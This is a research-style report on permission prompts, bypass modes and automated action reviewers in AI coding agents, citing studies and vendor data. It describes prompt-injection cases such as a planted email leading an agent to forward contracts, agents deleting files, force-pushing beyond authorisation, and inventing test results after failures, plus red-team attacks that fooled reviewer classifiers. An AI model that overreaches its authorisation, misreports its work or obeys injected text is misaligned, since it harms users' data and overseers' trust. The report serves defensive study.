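*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) came from GitHub issue trackers, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated consequence.

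The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define a set of causes, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its output. They counted the user's review of the agent's actions as a contributing cause in 105 reports. Of these, 80 involved a user who had let actions run without approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, so at least six involved both. One uninformative prompt asked the user to approve "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains.

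These figures don't show how often prompts mislead people, because nobody knows how many prompts users answered in the same period. People are also more likely to report lost files than a prompt that helped them stop a bad command. Some harm never becomes public because the user doesn't notice it. Among the reports that recorded whether the user knew about the harm, 8% came from security researchers and involved users who never found out.

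The 31 reports establish that uninformative prompts are a weakness in products people use. The count for automatic approval is larger, but that doesn't make it the bigger problem. A user who has switched prompts off can't be misled by one, and Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch them off partly because the prompts are uninformative.

### What each kind of prompt reveals

Wang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of display in the products and prototypes they reviewed. Each leaves a different gap for a careful reader.

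| What the prompt shows | What the user can learn | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow this action?" | That the agent wants to do something | The action, its target and its effects |
| The raw command | The exact text, including any file names and addresses in it | What the scripts and programs it starts will do |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Why the system considers the action risky | Any risk that the explanation misses |
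| A file difference | Which lines in a file will change | What new code will do when it runs |
| A plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The exact commands and recipients |
| A summary that expands | The main point, with details on request | Whatever the user doesn't open |

The best display depends on the action. A reader can see from the raw request that the contracts are being forwarded, but can learn almost nothing from it about what "make clean" will do.

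A raw command can also make a harmless action hard to understand. When Zhong and colleagues asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, the approval prompt showed a small script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command for editing files in place. Choosing that option would have allowed the agent to make any edit of that kind without asking.

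Developers seem to be aware of the gap. The developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and were less sure what happened behind the scenes. The researchers recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible. None of the six displays necessarily shows this, although it may be the most useful thing to know before deciding how closely to look.

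### Why the agent's own description is weak evidence

A plain-English description of the action may not fill the gap. The model writes the description in an approval request, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out, and the text that hijacked the agent can influence the description as well as the action. In the inbox example, the stranger's message said that the contracts were needed "for verification". An agent that believes this may tell the user it is sending files for verification, and the user would then be relying on the attacker's explanation.

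The description can be wrong even without an attack. An agent that hasn't read the Makefile may describe "make clean" as removing old build files when it does something else. The description then repeats the mistake the prompt is supposed to catch. Agents are also unreliable at reporting problems afterwards. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of harm or demonstrated attacks. Where they could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of reports and gave a false account, for example by inventing test results, in another 11%. These are percentages of published failures, so they don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work.

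*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that a prompt first show the harness's reason for asking, then anything the agent wrote. The harness could also write a plain sentence by filling in a template with the tool, file and recipient from the actual request. "Send three files to this address" is as easy to read as the agent's version and doesn't depend on the model's honesty. The template can't explain why the agent wants to send them, so the agent's reason may still be worth showing, as long as the prompt labels it as the agent's claim. The harness must run exactly the action the user approved, and ask again if that action changes.

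### When the important fact lies in an earlier step

Sometimes even a complete and accurate description of an action is not enough for the user to judge it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note in the files leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name looks normal. The request breaks the user's instructions only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

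Their experiment also tested three prompts that were more informative than the conventional one, each on another 20 people. The second prompt added the exact details of the request, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of what the action would do. For the invoices, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The user still had to decide whether that was allowed.

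| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People denied more harmless requests as the prompts became more detailed, so some of the improvement came from greater suspicion. The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of how much. Between the first prompt and the last, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, while the threshold fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. If the threshold had stayed the same, the catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 65% instead of 76%. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the improvement came from people getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless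 ones.

Stating the consequence has a less certain benefit than providing the facts. After adjustment, people who saw the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than those who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

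The statements in the experiment were also correct, which a real product could not guarantee. In a separate test without human participants, the software that tracks where data came from detected 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A confident statement that left out a violation might be worse than no statement. Hossain and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether people would notice the error.

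The more informative prompt also took twice as long to answer as the conventional one. For a user who sees 15,000 prompts a year, an extra 17 seconds each would add about 70 hours, so it is practical only for a few consequential actions.

### Running the command before deciding

For shell commands, the most direct way to find out what will happen is to run the command somewhere safe. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this in five steps:

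1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, the sandbox in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command in the container with the network switched off. It records what the command does and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It turns the record into a short effects report. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted network connections, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it includes the changed lines.
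4. A language model separate from the agent compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes on the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

An allowed command runs only once, because Caper keeps the result of the trial. The third step is necessary because a raw record is far too long to review. In one set of tests, the median record was 62.5 kilobytes and the median report was 0.9 kilobytes. In one task, a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program. The program also replaced the contents of a source file with a comment. The report showed the replacement, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then copied the files itself and finished the deployment without damaging the source.

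Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, contains 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% for Claude Code's auto mode, the best of the six, and 19.7% with no approval step.

The researchers' second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. As with the two Makefiles, each task is paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper blocked the command in 1.0% of the safe versions.

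The researchers also gave the same approving model different information about these tasks.

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the effects report, the model prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the harmless commands. Predicting the effects from the command and any readable files it referred to reduced the harm further but didn't solve the problem of blocking harmless commands. The model could tell the dangerous tasks from their harmless twins only when it was given the observed effects.

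YoloFS-Ext suits Caper unusually well, because every harm in it is a change to a file, which the report is designed to show. SABER is more varied, and there the gain was smaller and the agent completed fewer tasks safely, 48.6% with Caper compared with 57.4% with no approval step. Each system attempted each task only once. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring rules after finding false positives, but Caper also had the lowest rate of harm under the original rules, at 9.0% compared with at least 16.0% for the others.

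Caper's approver is a model, so these results don't show whether an effects report would help a person. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some reason to think it would, since people made better decisions when they had the relevant facts. But when a weaker model was the approver, the effects report cut the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, while the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The increase in harm could be chance, but there is no sign that the report helped the weaker model catch more dangerous tasks. A hurried person might likewise treat the report as a reason to approve more quickly.

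Rollback also can't recall data that has already left the computer, so Caper switches the network off during the trial. It can then report that a command tried to connect to an outside address without letting any data out. This method doesn't work for an action whose purpose is to reach someone else. Sending the contracts as a trial would already leak them, so the user has to see the recipient and the attachments first. A trial can also mislead if a program behaves differently the next time it runs.

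### Reviewing the changes before they become permanent

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, a system that leaves the final decision to a person. The agent works normally, but YoloFS keeps its changes in a separate staging area and leaves the original files unchanged. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state. The agent cannot commit its own changes. At the end, the user sees everything the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and either commits or discards the changes.

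Staging can't undo reading a secret, so YoloFS asks the user first. Suppose a project contains a malicious component that tries to read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. An ordinary prompt would ask the user to approve "cargo build", a standard command for building software. YoloFS lets the build start, stops it when it tries to open the key, and asks the user whether to allow that. Most programmers would find the second question much easier to answer.

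The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script had deleted the source code folder, and Claude treated the deletion as normal for a deployment. Another script had overwritten the project's settings with plausible new ones. Showing the effects was not enough in these cases because Claude misjudged whether they belonged to the task.

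Zhong and colleagues count the three remaining cases as correctable by the user because the changes were still waiting for review, but no people took part in the test. A developer would probably notice that the source code was gone, but might well accept the new settings, as Claude did. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test based on work on the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to check one by one.

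The 35.3% rate of harm that Wu and colleagues report for YoloFS on their second benchmark has a related limitation, because they measured the staged files when the agent would have handed them to the user. The figure therefore includes damage that a careful user could still have rejected. On SABER, the rate was 21.2%, slightly higher than with no approval step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to passwords that the agent had already sent, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The version they tested also blocked nothing, so it lacked the prompts that YoloFS uses to protect secrets.

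Staging replaces many small decisions with one large one. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, but this count excludes the final review. In that review, the user has much better information than a command prompt provides. However, the review comes when the work appears finished and discarding everything would waste a lot of work, which may make a user reluctant to look for problems.

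## How users and products remove the prompt

More informative prompts take longer to answer, and many users are already removing the short ones. They usually do this in stages, for sensible reasons, and at each stage they stop seeing another kind of action before it happens.

### From "don't ask again" to bypass mode

Users often start removing prompts by choosing "don't ask again", which stores an allow rule. If a developer chooses it for the command that runs a project's tests, the harness then runs that command without asking. At first, the developer misses nothing of interest. But the command runs whatever test code the project contains at the time, and the agent can change that code, so the command may later run tests the developer never approved.

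Users can also write allow rules in a settings file. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had done this for shell commands, according to Anthropic's August article. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the rule writers, about 24% of active users wrote a very broad rule. Either way, a large group had given the agent a way to run any command without the user seeing it first. Anthropic also reports growth of about five percentage points every five weeks.

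Rules that allow an interpreter are nearly as broad. For example, the rule "Bash(python:*)" allows any command that starts with "python". Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever instructions it is given, and here the agent writes them. Those instructions can delete a folder, read a password file, send contracts to a stranger's server or start any other program on the computer. A developer who wrote the rule to stop prompts about a small data-cleaning script has also allowed all of this.

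Claude Code checks for attempts to delete important folders, such as the user's home folder, with rm or rmdir, but Anthropic's documentation warns that other approved commands can delete the same folders. In the mode where a model reviews the agent's actions, Claude Code suspends broad approval rules because they would let commands skip the review. It restores the rules when the user leaves that mode.

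Another setting, called accept edits, lets the agent create and change files in the working folder without asking. It also lets the agent run common file commands, including those that move and delete files. Anthropic suggests it for people who prefer to review changes afterwards. Reviewing afterwards works well for an edited file, because the user can compare it with the previous version, but not for a deleted file that has no other copy.

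Bypass mode removes nearly all the remaining prompts. The first time a user starts Claude Code in this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. Claude Code stores the answer and doesn't show the dialog in later sessions. The user still gets a prompt for anything covered by an ask rule and for commands that would delete an important folder. Recent versions let the user turn off the deletion prompt as well, with the setting CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. In bypass mode, the user learns about most actions from the agent's output as it scrolls past or by noticing their effects afterward.

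A user can also enter bypass mode by approving a plan. If the session started with bypass mode available, the option that approves the plan also switches off prompts for the rest of the session. The user has seen the planned steps but won't see the commands that carry them out.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is a poor measure of risk because it counts someone who once silenced a test command the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% is more worrying because Anthropic's documentation says that bypass mode offers no protection against prompt injection and should be used only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. Anthropic hasn't reported how many of those sessions ran in isolated environments. It also counted sessions rather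 than people, so a few heavy users could account for many of them.

### Experience and time pressure

Users let agents run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

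Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and intervene when something goes wrong. It also notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who have run 750 sessions are also heavy users, who may have wanted more automation from the start.

Interrupting an agent is a weaker safeguard than answering a prompt, because somebody has to be watching and has to react before the action finishes. Summer Yue was watching when OpenClaw deleted her email but couldn't stop it in time. People also seem to interrupt mostly for reasons other than preventing harm. The Decoder lists five reasons, which together account for 68% of interruptions. The most common were that the agent needed missing context or a correction (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or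 doing too much (17%). None of the five was danger, although some corrections may have prevented harm.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed practitioners, who described how they respond to permission prompts. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another described a deadline three hours away and said, "I'm not going to read anything." A third felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

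Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 40.2% sometimes let the agent run with little monitoring. Still, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, so some presumably read carefully in one situation and skim in another. For instance, 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

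These figures are self-reported by volunteers, and the researchers expect people to understate how careless they have become. The survey is more useful as evidence that people relax for different reasons. It is reasonable to stop reading prompts because the agent works in a sandbox, but not because of a deadline, which doesn't make the next command any safer.

### What it costs to wait for a click

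The main drawback of a prompt is often the time the agent spends waiting for an answer. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes tests of the agent in Microsoft's code editor with its default approvals. The agent stopped nine times in one test and 13 times in another. Reading nine prompts at ten seconds each takes a minute and a half. But if the user is working on something else and takes an average of four minutes to notice each one, the agent is idle for 36 minutes. The user can avoid this delay only by watching the agent, which leaves no time for other work.

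GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gives the same reason for making an approval optional. When GitHub's agent proposes a change to a project, automated jobs test it. A person normally has to approve those jobs because they may have access to passwords and other secrets, but waiting for approval delays the test results the agent's work depends on. Since March 2026, project administrators have been able to skip the approval, although GitHub kept it as the default.

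Waiting becomes more of a problem when one person runs several agents. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually has three or four Claude Code sessions going and checks on them when he needs to. If all of them sent him prompts, he would have to remember what each agent was doing before he could judge its request. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that this context matters, because people caught more harmful requests when the prompt included the earlier steps. An agent can also start helper agents, which are even harder to follow. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said of their activity, "you can't really perceive that."

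A single unanswered prompt can stop an agent that is running overnight. Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had asked for permission at 10:05 and waited, he would have lost almost the whole night's work. At the software company Gusto, scheduled agents compile daily notes from GitHub, the chat service Slack and the task tracker Jira. The person who reads the notes doesn't see what the agent did to produce them. Other people can write in all three, so an attacker could plant instructions there for an agent to read while nobody is watching.

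Such long runs were still unusual in early 2026. The Decoder reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time, and only one work step in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. But the 45-minute figure had nearly doubled in three months. Vorwerck writes that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did when manual approval was the default.

Anthropic says that among the Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, users produce about 25% more pull requests. But people who choose this mode may already be more productive or have work that suits long unattended runs, and Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison that would rule this out. A pull request is also only a proposal that someone has to review, so the increase means more work for reviewers. Yu and colleagues found that people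 who repeatedly review agents' pull requests approve more of them over time. Some of the checking that used to happen at the prompt has therefore moved to the review of the finished code, which can catch a bad change but can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending contracts to a stranger.

### Vendors change the default

Until 2026, it was mostly users who removed prompts, but vendors now do it for them. Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026) as a preview that users had to switch on (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to change. Organisations that use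 Anthropic's configuration for American health data still start in Manual mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many app users don't program, but the safety data Anthropic published with the August change came only from Claude Code. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous shell commands, while the non-programmers in Yan's study who decided on every action blocked more than half of the overreach. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that removing prompts could take more protection away from app users than from developers.

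According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" setting on 22 May 2026 and released Auto-review as the recommended default a week later. Auto-review runs known-safe actions immediately, runs shell commands in a sandbox where possible and sends the rest to a model. Users who want a prompt for everything can still choose the "Allowlist" setting and leave the list empty, but they have to work that out themselves.

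Cursor also used the approval prompt to move people to the new mode. In *Run mode not respected*, a post on Cursor's forum, Boudreaux reported that the prompt contained a box labelled "Enable Auto-review", already ticked. He had deliberately chosen Allowlist, but approving a single command with the box ticked changed the setting for all his later work. A reply, apparently from the company, called the box "an intentional nudge" and accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent. In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user had switched the mode each time he approved a command without unticking the box, and thought the program kept losing his settings. A pre-ticked box is most effective on people who approve without reading, so their agreement is weak evidence that they want the new mode.

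OpenAI and Microsoft have been slower to change the default for new sessions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar automated reviewer that OpenAI added to Codex in April. Before that, users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access with none. OpenAI says that sessions with the reviewer on stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. But Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, found in May that Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default. Codex needs approval for fewer actions than Claude Code in Manual mode, though, because it runs by default in a sandbox with no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company turns the automated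 reviewer on for its own staff.

Microsoft's VS Code editor offers three approval levels: default approvals, bypass and Autopilot. GitHub (2026) says that in Autopilot, agents approve their own actions, retry after errors and continue until the task is done. Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default smarter agents* reported in June that Microsoft had enabled Autopilot by default for everyone, but Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* still says sessions start in default approvals. Most likely, "enabled by default" means that Autopilot became available in the menu without the preview setting that users had to turn on in March.

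Employers bear much of the risk when staff skip the prompts, and some tools let them prevent it. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) explains that since June, a company's administrators have been able to block bypass mode in Copilot's command-line tool and in VS Code. Claude Code has an equivalent setting.

### When nobody is there to answer

A product that still requires approval needs a rule for what to do when nobody responds. Existing rules would have very different results if a hijacked agent tried to forward the contracts at 2 a.m.

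| What happens without an answer | Example | Result for the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits | Claude Code when a user's ask rule applies | They stay private, but the agent makes no progress |
| The harness denies the action | Claude Code run from a script | They stay private unless the agent finds another route |
| A message goes to a person elsewhere | Nuro's prototype, which used Slack | Depends on what the message shows and how carefully the person reads it |
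| A model decides | Claude Code's auto mode | Depends on the model |
| The action runs without approval | Cursor's cloud agents; bypass mode | The agent sends them if it has access to the files and the mail |

Automatic denial suits unattended work best when someone has listed the necessary actions in advance. In its "dontAsk" mode, Claude Code runs approved actions and refuses everything that would otherwise cause a prompt. It also prevents the agent from asking the user questions. But an overnight job can fail because its author forgot to list one harmless command, and the easiest fix is a broader allow rule.

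Claude Code combines waiting and denial when an agent tries to delete an important folder. In auto and bypass modes, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody presses a key, the harness denies the command and sends the agent instructions for what to do instead, so the rest of the job can continue. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further such commands immediately until the user sends a new message. Each of the first three prompts therefore delays an absent user's job by at most two minutes, and a user who is present can stop the countdown to think.

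Sending approval requests to a phone or a chat keeps a person involved without requiring them to stay at the screen. Zhou built a prototype at Nuro in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to Slack for someone to review. He dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode. A chat message has less room for the log of earlier steps that people need to judge a request, and one sent at 2 a.m. will probably go unread until morning.

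When a model approves actions in place of the user, the user may still be needed if it refuses one. In an ordinary session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. A scripted run has nobody to prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. Cursor runs each of its cloud agents on a separate machine and never asks for approval. This protects the user's own computer but not anything else the agent can reach, such as a mailbox or a company database.

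### The argument over keeping people involved

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, disagree that the need for human oversight is fading. They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automation that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. They use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to summarise their view that agents have the same effect on their users.

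They add that bad oversight could make the agents worse, because companies train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the company counts the approval as a success, the next model learns to write plans that are easy to skim, and users look even less closely.

Mitchell and colleagues don't defend today's approval prompts. They count approval fatigue among the failures, and they blame developers and employers for leaving the whole burden to users. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding sheer output. They also want actions to be approved by someone who doesn't benefit from them. An ordinary approval prompt doesn't meet that last condition, because the person who answers it is the one waiting for the work to finish.

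They answer the objection that users will adapt, as people did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They agree that better tools would help, but point out that explanations only work on someone who is still thinking critically. They also think the hope that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary depends on abilities nobody has demonstrated.

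The evidence for this position is uneven. Studies of automation have long found that operators lose skill and awareness, but much of the evidence on AI concerns chatbots and essay writing, or consists of users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility but don't show it happening, and they have no experiment in which approving an agent's actions made people worse at judging them.

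Supporters of fewer prompts reply that a prompt doesn't protect users if they don't read it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, in its autonomy study, warned policymakers against requiring approval for every action because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. In Anthropic's later experiment, testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands, which considerably strengthens that warning. A model that checks the agent's actions would also be an improvement for the many users who had already switched to bypass mode and had no check.

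But the reply applies only when somebody is there to click. When the user is asleep, a prompt holds back the action even if the user wouldn't have read it carefully. Products that remove prompts so that agents can work overnight also remove this protection. The reply is a reason not to ask about every action, but it doesn't show that people should stop deciding on the few that could do serious harm.

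The customers in Vorwerck's article, whom Anthropic chose because they like auto mode, still make some of those decisions themselves. Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks every call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens." Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three should be able to give each request more attention than someone who answers a hundred a day. But if Mitchell and colleagues are right, these three users may also know less about what the agent has been doing. Neither that paper nor Anthropic's experiment measures which effect is larger.

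## Replacing the person with an automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex both use a second model to review actions before the agent takes them, but they differ in which actions the model reviews and what it can read.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described the process in March:

1. When the agent reads a file, a web page or the result of a command, a separate program scans the text for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning to what the agent reads.
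2. The agent proposes an action. If the action only reads or searches, or a narrow allow rule covers it, the harness runs it without review.
3. The harness also runs edits to files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control.
4. All other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A fast first check answers only whether to block, under instructions to block when in doubt.
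5. If the answer is to block, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it makes the final decision.
6. An action that passes runs immediately. If the classifier blocks it, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way without working around the block.
7. After repeated blocks, the harness stops the agent and returns to manual approval.

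The classifier compares each action with more than 20 rules on what to block, such as sending internal data outside or disabling logs. It then checks whether the action is on a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

The classifier judges authorisation from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds the results of those calls because hostile text usually arrives in them. In the inbox example, the classifier would receive the request for a summary and the proposal to forward three files to an outside address. It wouldn't receive the stranger's email, so the injected line couldn't influence it directly. It could still determine that a summary doesn't require forwarding contracts.

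The harness also removes the agent's own explanations, because a mistaken or hijacked agent may give persuasive reasons for its actions. When Anthropic restored both kinds of text, the classifier caught less overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the least overreach but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Withholding results can leave the classifier without facts it needs. If the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. By August, Anthropic had begun to give the classifier selected facts, such as whether code is about to go to a public repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It had also added "hard denies" for actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. A user who wants one of these actions has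 to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Helper agents need an extra check because their instructions come from the main agent but look like a user's request to a classifier that sees only the helper. The classifier therefore also reviews the task when the main agent hands it over. It checks the helper's actions again at the end, but by then it can only add a warning.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

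Codex starts in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the automated reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to the user, mostly requests to act outside the sandbox.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reading, edits in the project folder, actions under narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules already permit |
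| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, tool calls, selected facts | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| Further checks by the reviewer | None described | It can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does |
| Repeated blocks | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | End of the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
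| User's way to overrule a block | Give the go-ahead, except for hard denies | Approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer may still refuse |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in three, which reduced the interruptions from 720 to three. However, nobody reviews actions inside the sandbox, where the agent can still do harm, for example to the project's own files.

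The companies made opposite choices about whether the reviewer sees tool results. OpenAI's reviewer does, so it can read a list of jobs and find out who owns the one the agent wants to cancel, but it also reads any text an attacker has planted for the agent to read. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide guarantees.

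### What the companies measured themselves

Anthropic's March tests used real tool calls, real cases of overreach, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. Anthropic reported separate results for the fast first check.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harm through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

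Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks are mistakes. Of 15,000 actions a year, three of them harmful, this classifier would block about 60 harmless actions and two or three harmful ones. A person who refused that many good requests would hold up their own work, but a wrongly blocked agent usually tries something else, so an automated reviewer can be more suspicious than a person.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

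OpenAI's results look better, but they come from invented cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside addresses. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it allowed weren't serious.

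On real traffic, the automated reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily false alarms, because users approve some requests without reading them.

### Tests with outside partners

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. In that test, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that comparison includes the attacks Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the new version, so some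 of the gain may come from blocking more actions in general, including harmless ones.

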